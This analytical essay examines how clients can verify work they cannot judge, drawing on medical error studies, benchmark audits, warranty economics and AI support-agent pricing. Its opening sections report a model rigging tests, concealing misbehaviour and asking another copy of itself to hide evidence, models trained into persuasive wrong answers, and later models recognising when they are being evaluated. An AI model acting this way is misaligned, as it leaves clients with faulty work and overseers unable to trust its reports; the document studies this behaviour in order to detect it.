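Someone who looked only at test results would have estimated a time horizon more than 20 times higher than METR's usual method gives. A client who relies on a test suite to judge an agent's program can make the same mistake. Tests make adequacy easy to check only if the agent can't read them, change them or find the answers nearby. METR also had access to the model's raw reasoning, which sellers usually hide from clients.

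### Whether this counts as fraud

Convincing wrong answers and rigged tests have the same effect as fraud, because the client accepts work she would have rejected if she had understood it. Whether the agent intends that effect is disputed.

The evidence for something like intent is strongest in METR's report. METR observed that GPT-5.6 Sol concealed misbehaviour as well as cheating. OpenAI's own incident reports included attempts by the model to get another copy of itself to hide evidence. Someone who has merely misunderstood a task has no obvious reason to do that. (OpenAI had the right to review METR's report before publication, but METR states that the review did not change its conclusions.)

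On the other reading, training keeps whatever behavior scored well. A model can pick up a persuasive manner this way without any aim to deceive, and sometimes without the information it would need to answer correctly. The model lacked that information for most of the story questions in Wen and colleagues' study. They called the effect "unintended", meaning that the developers had not intended it, which leaves open whether the model aimed to deceive. Some of the cheating in METR's tests may also come from unclear instructions, since METR believes that the prompt and the wording of a task affect how often models cheat.

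Wen and colleagues also tried a probe, a program that checks a model's internal activity for signs of deception. It was almost perfect at finding flawed programs from a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write them, but did little better than guessing on programs from Wen and colleagues' own model. Their model may not have been deceptive, or the probe may detect only deception that was deliberately trained.

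More capable models should make fewer honest errors, but a dishonest agent would be harder to catch if it were more skilled. METR warns that it might become more worried if future models show far less of this behaviour, because those models may have learned to avoid detection.

Errors that have passed one kind of check tend to pass it again, so a client who relies on the signals that training rewarded will overestimate the quality of the work she accepts. Suppose half of an agent's programs are wrong and she approves 80% of the right ones. If she also approves 29.6% of the wrong ones, as Wen and colleagues' judges did before the model was trained, 27% of the programs she accepts are faulty. If she approves 47.9% of the wrong ones, as the judges did after the training, that share rises to 37%. Whether or not the agent means to deceive her, she needs a check that it was not trained on and cannot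 access. Since the agent has no money to lose, a financial penalty can work only through the firm that runs it.

### How much checking the operator pays for

That firm, the operator, can catch some errors before the client sees them by looking up sources, comparing answers from several models or paying a person to review the work. These checks cost money, and the client can't see how much checking the operator does.

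*Agentic AI and Hallucinations* (Iyidogan and Ozkes, 2025) models an operator that buys answers from a model developer, checks them and resells them. More checking means fewer errors, but each further reduction costs more than the last. A client who receives a hallucination leaves for good. Without repeat business, the operator would not check at all, because the client has already paid by the time she learns that the answer is wrong. With repeat business, it checks as long as the profit it expects from keeping her exceeds what it would save by not checking. Competition can't push the price down to cost, because an operator that earned nothing from a client would lose nothing if she left, and so would not check.

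In the paper's numerical example, an unchecked answer costs the operator 0.05 and is wrong 20% of the time. At the highest level of checking the market reaches, the operator spends another 0.49 per answer and the error rate falls to 5%. (The rate stated in the paper is below 2%, but the paper's formula gives 5%.) A client with little at stake gains 1 from a right answer and loses 1.5 from a wrong one, so the service is worth about 0.87 to her. The price has to be about that, which leaves the operator a profit of 0.33. More checking would drive this client away. A client with a lot at stake gains 3 from a right answer and loses 10 from a wrong one, and would pay up to 2.35.

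Iyidogan and Ozkes find that operators check more, and charge more, when more of their clients have a lot at stake. They expect this to produce carefully verified services in law and medicine. But their model assumes that clients notice every hallucination, and clients often can't do that with a credence good. The table uses their numbers and the same amount of checking, and varies only the share of errors that clients notice.

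| Share of errors the client notices | Profit per answer needed to keep the operator checking | Price |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.33 | 0.87 |
| Half | 0.50 | 1.04 |
| One in ten | 1.87 | 2.40 |
| None | No profit is enough | – |

If clients notice only half the errors, the price is too high for those with little at stake. If they notice one in ten, it is too high for everyone, so the operator would have to offer less checking at a lower price. Clients in law and medicine have a lot at stake, which makes them willing to pay more, but they rarely notice errors, and that could easily cancel the effect.

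Kalai and colleagues' double-answer check needs three calls to the model instead of one, and it leaves many more questions without an answer. An operator that uses it may lose clients to a rival whose agent always gives one.

To decide how much to check, a delegator also needs to know how often the agent is wrong. The error rates on Kalai and colleagues' questions are little help, because those questions ask for facts such as the years a particular man was vice-president. The evidence on medical work is thin. Of the 21 sources reviewed in *Artificial intelligence hallucinations in large language models for medical education and healthcare*, only five were empirical studies or evaluations of models. The reviewers did not combine the results into an overall rate because the sources differed too much in the models they covered, the outcomes they measured and what they counted as a hallucination.

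## Measuring expert error that clients never notice

A client who can't judge an expert's work can't report how often it is wrong. Medical researchers have worked on this problem for decades and have three main ways to count errors that patients miss.

| Method | How a case enters the count | Who decides what was right | What researchers count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standardized patients | Researchers invent the case and send an actor | The researchers, before the visit | Wrong diagnoses, missing treatment, unnecessary treatment |
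| Autopsy | A patient dies and someone requests an autopsy | A pathologist | Diagnoses the doctors missed |
| Record review | Researchers draw a patient's file | Other doctors, who usually know how the case ended | Injuries, or care the reviewers consider wrong |

All three have counterparts for AI agents, and they can mislead in similar ways.

### Actors with a known illness

A doctor's records may show that she prescribed antibiotics for pneumonia, but not whether the patient had pneumonia. *Simulated patients and their reality* explains that researchers who studied real patients in India could not compare the care a patient received with the care he needed if the first diagnosis might be wrong.

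Researchers can measure errors that patients never notice by using standardized patients, because the researchers choose the illness. They recruit someone from the area, train him to describe the same symptoms to every clinician, and question him after each visit. Kwan, Daniels and colleagues (2019), in *Use of standardised patients for healthcare quality research*, give the example of a man who says he woke up with crushing chest pain. A clinician who sends him home with antibiotics has made a mistake, whatever she writes in his file. In Nairobi, one combination of errors was to diagnose a heart attack as pneumonia, prescribe antibiotics and give no aspirin, which both overtreated and undertreated the patient.

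Kwan and colleagues report that clinicians in these studies typically reach the correct diagnosis less than half the time. In a 2015 study of tuberculosis care in Delhi, Das and others found that clinicians handled 52 of 250 visits correctly.

Some of these clinicians knew what to do. Researchers can test this by giving a clinician a written case and separately sending her an actor with the same symptoms. The difference between the two results is called the know-do gap. *Lessons on the quality of tuberculosis diagnosis from standardized patients* (Daniels, Kwan and colleagues, 2019) reports a gap of 47 percentage points in China and 62 in Delhi, so an exam would have made these clinicians look far better than they were in practice.

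Researchers can also find out what causes the gap by changing the actor's script. *What drives poor quality of care for child diarrhea?* (Wagner, 2024) examines why Indian providers often fail to prescribe oral rehydration salts, a cheap and effective treatment. When the patient said they preferred the salts, prescribing rose by 27 percentage points. Providers' belief that patients didn't want the salts explained 42% of the missing prescriptions, while financial incentives explained only 5%. An expert who is neither greedy nor ignorant can still undertreat a client because he misjudges what she wants.

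Money seems to matter more for antibiotics in China. Currie, Lin and Meng (2014), in *Addressing antibiotic abuse in China*, used actors posing as patients to remove the doctor's financial incentive and separate its effect from that of patient demand. They concluded that the overuse came mainly from doctors. The two studies concern different drugs and health systems, so they don't conflict, but they show the risk of assuming the same cause everywhere.

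The method works only if clinicians don't recognize the actors, because those who do will probably take more care, which would make the measured error rate too low. According to Kwan and colleagues, clinicians in the Delhi study recognized a very small percentage of the actors, and audio recordings confirmed that the actors remembered the visits accurately.

Actors can't fake a broken leg or a pregnancy, and researchers have not yet validated the method for repeated visits to the same clinician, which a chronic illness might require. Actors also describe their symptoms clearly, whereas a real patient may give a confused account that misleads a competent doctor. Even when researchers know which illness the actor is portraying, they have to decide what counts as good care, because a clinician may ask the right questions and then prescribe a useless drug. Kwan and colleagues warn that rankings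 of clinicians change a lot depending on whether researchers score the questions, the treatment or the unnecessary drugs.

### Which deaths get an autopsy

An autopsy can find errors in the care of real patients, including those too ill for an actor to imitate. The pathologist examines the body and compares the findings with the doctors' diagnoses. Researchers count a major error when the doctors missed the main diagnosis or the underlying cause of death. They separately count errors that may have affected the outcome, since some missed diseases would have killed the patient anyway.

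*The decline of the hospital autopsy* (2004) cites a systematic review that found medians of 23.5% and 9% for these rates across published series of autopsies. After adjusting for changes in who had an autopsy, the reviewers found that major errors had become about a fifth less common with each decade.

The finding that doctors got the main diagnosis wrong in nearly a quarter of cases applies only to patients who had an autopsy, and most patients who die never have one. Suppose 1,000 patients die in a hospital, 100 have an autopsy, and 25 of those autopsies reveal a major error. Without further assumptions, the error rate for all 1,000 deaths could be anywhere from 2.5%, if the doctors made no major errors with the other 900 patients, to 92.5%, if they made one with every one of them. More careful autopsies on the same 100 bodies wouldn't narrow that range.

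An assumption about how the 100 were chosen can narrow the range of possible error rates. If doctors mostly request autopsies when a death puzzles them, errors should be rarer among the other 900, and the overall rate should be no higher than 25%. But a doctor who suspects she made a mistake may prefer not to request an autopsy, and errors would then be more common among the 900.

Some evidence suggests that the choice of which deaths to autopsy matters less than one might expect. In several studies, doctors could predict poorly or not at all which autopsies would reveal a missed diagnosis. A Belgian intensive care unit autopsied 93% of the patients who died there and still found important missed diagnoses in 26% of those autopsies. The true rate among all its deaths was between about 24% and 31%, depending on how many of the remaining 7% also had one.

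Other evidence points to a larger effect. The systematic review estimated that an American hospital would find major errors in 24.4% of autopsies if it examined 5% of deaths, but in only 8.4% if it examined all of them. The lower figure is an extrapolation, because hardly any hospital examines every death. The Belgian unit found far more, though patients in intensive care may be harder to diagnose than others.

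The problem has grown because hospitals do fewer autopsies. In Australia, the share of hospital deaths followed by an autopsy fell from 21% to 12% in the decade to 2003. In *The vanishing nonforensic autopsy*, Shojania and Burton (2008) write that autopsies are rare even though they still often reveal errors, and discuss regional centres that would each perform many autopsies.

Even if every death led to an autopsy, autopsies would miss most of the harms that economists study in credence goods. A patient who has an unnecessary operation is like the driver who paid for an unnecessary cooler. If the patient recovers, any autopsy will probably happen years later.

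### Doctors who reread other doctors' records

Record review includes patients who survived. In the Harvard Medical Practice Study, researchers sampled about 30,000 records of patients treated in New York hospitals in 1984. Trained screeners picked out files with warning signs, such as an unplanned return to the operating room, and doctors reviewed those files. They found that medical care had injured 3.7% of patients and blamed negligence for 27.6% of those injuries, so negligence injured patients in about 1% of all admissions.

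Patients can be injured without any error, as when they react badly to a drug that was the right choice, and an error such as a wrong diagnosis may do no harm. A study by Auerbach and others (2024) counted diagnostic errors instead. Doctors at 29 American academic hospitals reviewed the records of 2,428 patients who had died or been moved to intensive care, and judged that 23% had suffered a diagnostic error. Errors are probably more common among these patients than among hospital patients in general.

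Another weakness is that the doctor under review wrote much of the file, so a symptom she never asked about may not appear in it. A reviewer can then find her diagnosis reasonable because the evidence against it is missing.

Reviewers also tend to know how the case ended. Hindsight bias is the tendency to see an outcome as more predictable once you know it, and knowing that an outcome was bad can also make people judge the same decision more harshly. In a 1991 experiment by Caplan and others, 112 anaesthetists judged written cases that had two versions, identical except that the patient's injury was temporary in one and permanent in the other. The share of ratings that called the care appropriate was 31 percentage points lower when the injury was permanent. Hiding the outcome from reviewers would reduce this bias, but that is difficult when the file includes a death certificate.

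### How much reviewers agree

If two reviewers often disagree about the same file, at least one of them is often wrong. The simplest measure is the percentage of files on which they agree, but it can be misleadingly high when errors are rare. Two reviewers who each labeled 10% of files as errors at random would still agree on 82% of files, mostly ones that neither labeled.

Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

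kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. If two reviewers agree on 88 files out of 100, when chance alone would produce agreement on 82, kappa is (0.88 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82), or 0.33. Each reviewer labels ten files as errors, but only four of these are the same files, so a doctor accused by one reviewer has a 60% chance of being cleared by the other.

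In the Harvard study, reviewers agreed much more closely on whether medical care had injured the patient (kappa 0.61) than on whether negligence was to blame (kappa 0.24).

Disagreement between reviewers can distort estimates of how many deaths were preventable. Hayward and Hofer (2001) had 14 internists review 111 deaths at American veterans' hospitals, with several reviews for most deaths. The reviewers rated 22.7% of the deaths as at least possibly preventable, but the reliability of the ratings was only 0.34 for two reviewers. After adjusting for this disagreement and for how ill the patients already were, they estimated that only 0.5% of the patients who died would have lived at least another three months in good cognitive health with better care.

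Much of the gap comes from asking a different question, since many of the patients would soon have died anyway. But unreliable reviewers alone can make a rare problem look more common than it is. Suppose 20 of 1,000 deaths were preventable, and a reviewer spots all 20 but also wrongly flags 5% of the other 980. She reports 69 preventable deaths, more than three times the true number, and wrongly blames doctors for 49 of them.

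### Planted coding tasks with faulty answer keys

For AI agents, the closest equivalent of a standardized patient is a task whose answer the tester already knows. Coding benchmarks work this way. SWE-bench Verified, for example, has 500 tasks from public software projects. The agent gets a description of a fault and the program as it was before someone fixed it. Hidden tests then check whether the agent fixed the fault without breaking anything else.

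A researcher who trains an actor to play a patient chooses both the illness and the correct response. The tests in SWE-bench Verified came instead from the original projects, where programmers had written them to check one particular repair. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that one of its models did not consistently solve in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of the tasks.

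In one task, the tests load a function called "get_annotation", a name the description never mentions, so an agent that solves the problem with a function of any other name fails. In another, the tests check three repairs but the description specifies only one, so an agent can fail after doing everything the description specified.

The 59.4% comes to about 82 tasks, or 16% of the whole benchmark. An agent that solved everything except those tasks would score about 84%. The best models had reached 80.9%, so faulty tests could account for most of the remaining apparent failures.

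OpenAI also found that every leading model it tested could reproduce the original repair or details of the description for at least some tasks, because the projects are public and had ended up in the training data. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible from the description alone. Faulty tests make an agent's score too low, but we can't assume that this offsets the increase from memorized answers.

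OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation in July 2026. In eight months the best score on its 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3%. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of those tasks are broken. If so, about 512 are sound, and since the best model passed about 587, at least 75 or so of its passes came from broken tasks.

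Some tests check too little, so a model can pass a broken task with an incomplete repair. It may also pass by guessing or remembering a detail that the description leaves out. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the company Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark from its rankings because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories.

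Checking the answer key takes expert judgement, and reviewers disagree about it as they do about hospital records. An automated filter first flagged 286 of the 731 tasks. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 tasks to be broken, while human engineers judged 249 to be broken. They differed most over tests that check too little, which the engineers chose as the main problem in 9.4% of tasks and the agents in 4.1%. That difference matters because a test that accepts bad work leaves the client with a faulty program she believes is sound, whereas one that rejects good work leads to a second attempt.

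The way auditors choose tasks can hide this second kind of fault. OpenAI's first audit covered tasks that a model often failed, which is a good way to find tests that are too strict. A test that is too lenient tends to produce passes, so it would seldom enter such an audit. The second audit used a broader filter, but only the tasks it flagged got a full review. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, audits the whole set and judges 15% to 24% of the tasks unsolvable. That range is lower than OpenAI's estimate, but it leaves out tasks that an agent can pass with incomplete work.

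### Examining a random sample of finished work

A client can also have a specialist examine some of an agent's finished work in depth. If she has 200 legal memos from an agent, she can pay the specialist to read every case cited in some of them and search for cases the agent missed. Doing this for every memo would cost far too much.

Unlike a hospital, she can choose the memos at random, because no family has to consent and the work is still there to examine. If the specialist examines 20 randomly chosen memos and finds serious errors in five, the best estimate of the serious error rate across all 200 is 25%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 9% to 49%. That range is wide, but much narrower than the 2.5% to 92.5% that was possible from 100 autopsies when nobody knew how the hospital had chosen them.

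If she sends only the memos that looked odd to her, she loses this advantage, because the errors that matter most here are the ones that don't look odd. Even if a random sample of only 30 memos contains no serious errors, the true rate could still be almost 10%.

The result also depends on the specialist being right. If she faults good memos or misses the same mistakes the agent does, random selection won't correct for it.

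### Research graded by people who know the question

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested AI agents on work with no answer key. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and gave each question to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8, with six days and $3,000 of model use. An author of each original paper then graded the agent's paper on the conference's six-point scale.

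Because the originals were unpublished, the agents could neither remember the answers nor look them up. The graders had also spent months on the same questions, so they could notice mistakes that an ordinary reviewer would miss.

Both papers failed clearly, with scores of 2 and 1. The agents had read widely, repaired their computing environments and run hundreds of experiments without help, but the research was weak. One agent tried a few ways to detect when a model's data had changed, found that none worked, and concluded that no signal of such a change existed. The grader called this "a huge leap". A client who could check only that the code ran and the results were reproducible would have seen little wrong.

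Ordinary peer review would have been a poor measure of this. Kirgis and colleagues describe experiments in which NeurIPS had two committees judge the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and a second committee would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. These figures imply that each committee accepted about a quarter of the papers, so they would have agreed 62.5% of the time by chance. They agreed 75% of the time, which gives a kappa of about 0.33. By this rough calculation, research reviewers are about as consistent as the two hypothetical reviewers of hospital files above.

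The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had their own preferred approach to the question. Either could have made them harsher. They graded no papers by human teams, so we don't know how strictly they would have treated a person who had six days. A fairer test would mix the agent's papers with human ones and have specialists grade them without knowing which were which, though the agents' dense writing might still give them away. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge the problem of bias and have released the reviews so that others can judge. Two papers also can't establish an error rate, even though a run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the questions failed in similar ways.

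The study also shows why a reviewer should be tested on some good work as well as bad. Another AI reviewed the agents' drafts. It never recommended acceptance, and it found many of the faults that the human graders later criticized. But both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejects everything would have had the same record.

### When the expert recognizes the test

Kirgis and colleagues told the agents that they were being evaluated, partly because they consider it increasingly infeasible to hide this from capable models. In a small example from OpenAI's audit, GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning on one SWE-bench Verified task that hidden tests would check the new behaviour.

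A benchmark may therefore resemble the written case more than the visit from an actor, because it measures what an agent can do when the agent has signs that someone is checking. If agents have a know-do gap like that of the clinicians in Delhi, their benchmark scores will be a poor guide to how they handle an ordinary client's work. Even an honest agent can have such a gap if it puts in less effort when the instructions are vague or tries to please the client.

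The remedy in medicine is to make the test look like an ordinary patient. A law firm could similarly test an agent on an old, unpublished matter whose outcome the firm knows, using documents as untidy and instructions as vague as those in its current work. The firm would have to remove anything that reveals the date or the result, and it couldn't reuse the matter forever, because the answer may eventually reach the agent's training data.

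The firm could still be open about the testing. The clinicians in the Delhi study had consented to take part, but they didn't know which patient was the actor. A seller could likewise agree that some of the jobs sent to its agent will be tests, without knowing which ones. If the agent then takes more care with every job because it might be a test, the client's real work benefits too.

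## Warranties, refunds and payment by result

A law firm can estimate how often an agent's memos are wrong by checking a random sample, but the firm still bears the losses from the errors. A guarantee shifts some of those losses to the seller, who promises free repairs, a refund or damages if the work fails. Payment by result goes further, because the client owes nothing until the work has succeeded. Both arrangements depend on someone noticing when the work has failed, which the buyer of a credence good often can't do.

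### What a guarantee does when clients miss failures

Winand Emons's *The Theory of Warranty Contracts* (1989) surveys explanations of why sellers offer warranties. A warranty can insure the buyer, give the seller a reason to do good work, and signal that the seller's work is good.

In the standard market under liability, the expert charges a single price of about 5 and saves 4 by giving a client with a major problem the cheap treatment. He will do so unless his expected cost, which is the payment he has promised multiplied by the share of failures that clients notice, is at least 4.

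| Share of failures that clients notice | Smallest payment that deters undertreatment |
|---|---|
| 100% | 4 |
| 80% | 5 (a refund of the price) |
| 40% | 10 (the client's whole loss) |
| 10% | 40 |
| 1% | 400 |

A refund is a sufficient warranty for a car repair if a bad repair means the car leaks again the next day. But if a client discovers the gaps in a literature review only one time in ten, the seller would have to promise to pay back eight times his price.

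Unnoticed failures also weaken the signal. Suppose a good expert fails 10% of his clients and a bad one fails 40%, and clients will pay 1 more for work that comes with a refund of 5 if it fails. If clients notice every failure, the refund costs the good expert 0.50 per client and the bad one 2, so only the good one gains by offering it. If they notice one failure in five, the costs fall to 0.10 and 0.40, so the bad expert gains from offering it too, and a generous guarantee may mean only that the seller expects few claims.

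### An honest expert who pays for his mistakes

The honest expert from the earlier example, who is right 80% of the time, leaves 10 of every 100 clients with their problem. If he pays each of them 10, the guarantee costs him an average of 1 per client on top of the 4 he spends on treatment. The table shows the price he needs to break even at different levels of accuracy, assuming that clients notice every failure.

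| Diagnosis is right | Clients left with their problem | Break-even price without damages | Break-even price with damages of 10 | Client's average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| 90% | 5% | 4 | 4.50 | 5.50 |
| 80% | 10% | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| 70% | 15% | 4 | 5.50 | 4.50 |
| 60% | 20% | 4 | 6 | 4 |

The client's average gain is the same with and without damages, because she pays for the guarantee through a higher price. In return, she is certain to end up with either a solution or its full value.

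The guarantee can still reduce errors over time. An expert who improves his accuracy from 80% to 90% saves 0.50 per client in damages, so he can undercut his rivals. Without damages he would have saved nothing, and his clients might never have noticed the improvement. This matters for AI agents because their sellers can often improve accuracy by paying for more checks. But if clients notice only one failure in ten, the saving shrinks to 0.05 per client.

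The guarantee does not help clients whom he overtreats by mistake. Large payments can also make him overtreat on purpose, as the earlier calculation of penalties showed.

### Careless clients and experts who cannot pay

A driver with a warranty has less reason to look after her car. Suppose she would pay 0.50 to avoid the trouble of checking the coolant regularly, and the checks lower the chance of a breakdown by 10 percentage points. If a breakdown costs her 10, the checks save her 1 on average, so she makes them. If the garage pays for the whole loss, she gains nothing from the checks and stops making them.

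The client keeps checking only if she bears at least 5 of the loss, so damages can be at most 5. Damages of 5 deter the garage from undertreating only if clients notice at least 80% of failures. If they notice fewer, no single amount of damages keeps both the client and the garage careful. A garage can make the warranty conditional on regular servicing, but that also gives it grounds to reject claims.

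Curtis Taylor studied a related contract in *The Economics of Breakdowns, Checkups, and Cures* (1995). The owner of a machine pays an expert a fixed sum before anyone knows whether it needs repair, and the expert then provides any repairs it turns out to need. As under capitation, the expert can't profit from inventing a fault, but he also bears the cost if the owner neglects the machine.

Some experts can't afford the damages they promise. A mechanic with savings of 3 who guarantees to pay 10 risks only 3, so he still gains by undertreating even if his clients notice every failure. With insurance, clients would get their money. But if the insurer charges careful and careless mechanics the same premium, the mechanic no longer has a reason to be careful. To charge them different premiums, the insurer has to find out how good each mechanic's work is, which is the same problem the client had.

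### Lawyers who earn a share of what they win

An American lawyer who works for a contingency fee typically keeps about a third of what he wins for the client and gets nothing if he loses. The client can't judge his legal work, but she can see how much money he brings in. She still doesn't know what a better effort would have won, so a poor settlement may look like a success.

Suppose an insurer offers $60,000, and another 20 hours of work would raise the offer to $66,000. The lawyer could earn $150 an hour on other cases, so those hours would cost him $3,000. The extra work is worth doing, but he would get only $2,000 of the $6,000 gain, so he advises the client to accept the first offer. An hourly fee, like fee-for-service in medicine, instead encourages too much work.

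*The Impact of Fee Arrangement on Lawyer Effort* (1985), by Herbert Kritzer and others, found that lawyers on contingency fees worked fewer hours on smaller civil cases than lawyers paid by the hour. This fits the calculation, although some of the extra hours worked by lawyers paid by the hour may have been unnecessary.

Contingency fees also affect which cases lawyers accept. Eric Helland and Alexander Tabarrok (2003) compared American states with different limits on these fees, and malpractice claims in Florida before and after a limit took effect. They concluded that contingency fees raise the quality of lawsuits and shorten the time to settlement. A lawyer who earns nothing from a hopeless case has a reason to turn it down, which spares the client a bad lawsuit, but he also has a reason to turn down a sound claim that is small or expensive to prove. A quick settlement may mean that the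 lawyer worked efficiently or that he stopped too early.

### Doctors who earn bonuses for meeting targets

In 2004 Britain began paying family doctors for meeting quality targets, like controlling patients' blood pressure. Doctors could exclude patients for whom a target made no sense, such as the terminally ill. Tim Doran and others (2006) found that in the first year the typical English practice excluded 6% of patients and met its targets for 83% of the rest. About 1% of practices excluded more than 15%.

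A medical practice can raise its score without improving anyone's care by excluding patients who miss a target. If 80 out of 100 patients meet the target and the practice excludes 10 of the other 20, its score rises from 80% to 89%. The typical exclusion rate was low, which suggests that most practices did not abuse the rule, though a few may have.

Stephen Campbell and others (2009) found that care for asthma and diabetes improved faster after the payments began, but that progress slowed once practices reached the targets. Some care that earned no bonus got worse for patients with asthma or heart disease. In the United States, Ashish Jha and others (2012) compared 252 hospitals in a bonus programme with more than 3,000 outside it and found no evidence that the programme reduced deaths within 30 days.

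Payment for results can also discourage experts from taking difficult clients. Yujing Shen (2003) studied addiction treatment in Maine after the state tied some providers' funding to their performance. The most severe users became a smaller share of clients covered by the new contracts. Their share did not fall similarly among clients on Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people on low incomes, which did not use those contracts.

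### An AI agent that bills by the resolution

Sellers of AI agents charge by result mainly in customer support. The software company Intercom sells an agent called Fin that answers questions from a business's customers. The business pays, but only the customer can know whether the answer helped, and sometimes she can't tell either.

In *Fin AI Agent outcomes*, Intercom's guide to its charges for the agent, Sher gives a price of $0.99 per resolution. Intercom counts a resolution as "confirmed" if the customer says something like "that helped", and as "assumed" if they leave without asking for more help.

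| What happens after Fin answers | What the business pays |
|---|---|
| The customer says the answer helped | $0.99 |
| The customer leaves without another word | $0.99 |
| The customer leaves because the answer frustrated her | $0.99 |
| The customer asks for a person, or Fin detects frustration and hands over | Usually nothing |
| The customer comes back to the same conversation for more help | Intercom cancels the charge |

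The fourth row has an exception. Some businesses set Fin to collect information before it hands a customer over to a person. If the customer asks for a person but doesn't supply that information, Intercom counts the conversation as resolved and charges for it.

The rule for assumed resolutions counts a customer's silence as success. That is sometimes right, since satisfied customers often leave without replying. But a customer who gives up and telephones instead, or takes her business elsewhere, may not reply either. Even a confirmed resolution can be wrong. If Fin tells a customer that she has 60 days to return a coat when she has 30, she may thank it and discover the mistake a month later.

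*Fin's flawed resolution assumption* (bosbeest, 2025), a thread on Intercom's forum, describes one customer's check of four weeks of conversations. Fin had taken part in 40 and counted 16 as resolved, but the customer judged that it had not solved 9 of those. He put the true success rate at 12.5%, although 7 out of 40 is 17.5%. If Intercom billed for all 16, the business paid about $2.26 for each of the 7 problems Fin solved. This small sample from one unhappy customer can't establish how often Fin fails elsewhere.

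He thought the billing problem had already been fixed. At an event on 21 May 2025, Intercom had announced that it would not charge for a conversation if an employee of the business replied after Fin. In the thread, the company withdrew this and said it charges unless the customer asks for more help. When bosbeest pointed out that the promise had appeared on a huge slide next to the chief product officer, Intercom apologized and said it was considering changing how it measures resolutions. Its guide still allows a charge when an employee joins after Fin has answered and the customer has not asked for more help.

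He suspected that Intercom had withdrawn the rule because it feared abuse. A business could let Fin answer everything, have an employee add a line to each conversation, and pay nothing. This would be moral hazard on the client's side. The rule Intercom kept protects the company against it, but honest businesses pay even when an employee steps in because Fin's answer was wrong.

In Stripe's *Intercom on the evolution of value-based pricing for AI agents like Fin*, Intercom staff argue that the pricing moves risk to Intercom and that businesses can review what Fin resolved. But if an employee earns $30 an hour and takes two minutes to read a conversation, checking a 99-cent charge costs a dollar. It makes more sense to read a random sample and use the result when the contract comes up for renewal.

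### When the seller's own model checks the work

Zendesk, a competitor, charges only if a language model judges that the agent solved the customer's problem. Under the tiers Zendesk introduced on 18 May 2026, the model reads the conversation once the customer has been silent for 72 hours. The business pays for a conversation that passes, which Zendesk calls a "verified resolution", but not for one that fails, which it calls a "contained resolution".

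TechRadar's *Stop thinking of agents as software* treats this as a turning point, but the check itself dates back to at least August 2024, when Zendesk introduced rules requiring 72 hours of inactivity and an AI evaluation for conversations with its bots.

The check is better than counting every silence as a success. A model can detect that an answer didn't address the question or that the customer's last message was angry, but it can't determine from the text whether a promised refund arrived. It may also fail to detect a false statement about the returns policy for the same reason the agent made it.

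Whether the business saves money depends on how strict the evaluator is. Suppose 100 customers go quiet after an answer and the agent has solved 60 of their problems. This example uses Fin's price of 99 cents and a Zendesk price of $1.35, the middle of the range that The Next Web's *OpenAI has started letting some customers pay only when the AI works* gives for customers who commit to a volume in advance.

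| How the seller counts success | Conversations billed | Total bill | Cost per problem solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every silence | 100 | $99.00 | $1.65 |
| Evaluator passes 90% of solved and 30% of unsolved cases | 66 | $89.10 | $1.49 |
| Evaluator passes 90% of solved and 60% of unsolved cases | 78 | $105.30 | $1.76 |

The pass rates are invented. A buyer could estimate the real ones by having people judge a sample of conversations without seeing the evaluator's verdict.

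In its announcement, Zendesk describes the resolutions as "independently confirmed" by a dedicated evaluation model. The evaluator may be separate from the agent, but it belongs to Zendesk, which earns money each time the evaluator counts a conversation as resolved. This isn't evidence that Zendesk has made the evaluator lenient, and a seller that wants to keep its customers also has reasons to make it strict.

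Zendesk changed its performance figures at the same time. Its *Announcing changes to AI agent reporting* (2026) says the automated resolution rate now includes both verified and contained resolutions, and warns businesses that their rate may rise. If an agent handles 1,000 conversations, of which 400 are verified and 200 contained, the reported rate goes from 40% to 60% even though the agent works as before. Zendesk bills by verified resolutions only, so the verified figure is the better measure of how often the agent succeeds.

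Other sellers count resolutions differently. TechTarget's *Customer service AI pricing just turned into the biggest shell game* reports that HubSpot charges if the customer doesn't turn to a human within 72 hours, and criticizes vendors for still defining what counts as an outcome. Two agents with the same price per resolution can therefore cost very different amounts per solved problem.

### Charging for work that is harder to define

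At the end of August 2026, The Information's *OpenAI Starts Letting Some Customers Pay Only When the AI Works* reported that OpenAI had begun offering some major customers payment by result for tasks such as handling support conversations. The report cited a source familiar with the matter, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Lets Some Customers Pay Only When AI Performs* (2026). The Next Web could not verify the report independently and notes that the terms, customers and prices are unknown, so outsiders cannot tell who decides whether the AI has succeeded. OpenAI's own *A business that scales with the value of intelligence* only predicts that outcome-based pricing will emerge in fields such as drug discovery and financial modelling.

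A client who pays by the token pays for failed attempts too. Under outcome pricing, the seller covers the cost of failures at first and must recover it from the successes. If an attempt costs 40 cents, the seller must charge 50 cents per success to break even when 80% of attempts succeed, and a dollar when 40% do. The seller would therefore rather serve clients with easy problems, as would a lawyer on a contingency fee.

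Even when everyone can see a good result, they may disagree about its cause. PYMNTS reports that Salesforce negotiates some contracts based on how much its AI increases sales or cuts costs. But sales may also rise because of a new product or the Christmas season. The payments company Stripe therefore advises sellers to agree on explicit rules for attributing an outcome.

These difficulties may explain why few firms charge only for results. In a count of 65 software companies published by Mondaq, only four did, all in customer service, while 53 left the risk of poor performance with the customer. The practice may be more common among firms that build AI products. *Outcome Unit Gross Margin Is the Test of Outcome-Based AI Pricing* (Rike and Buchanan, 2026) cites a survey in which 23% of such firms used it, up from 18% six months earlier. The paper also reports that Intercom initially sold resolutions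 by its AI agent, Fin, at a loss, charging $0.99 for each when it expected them to cost $1.21.

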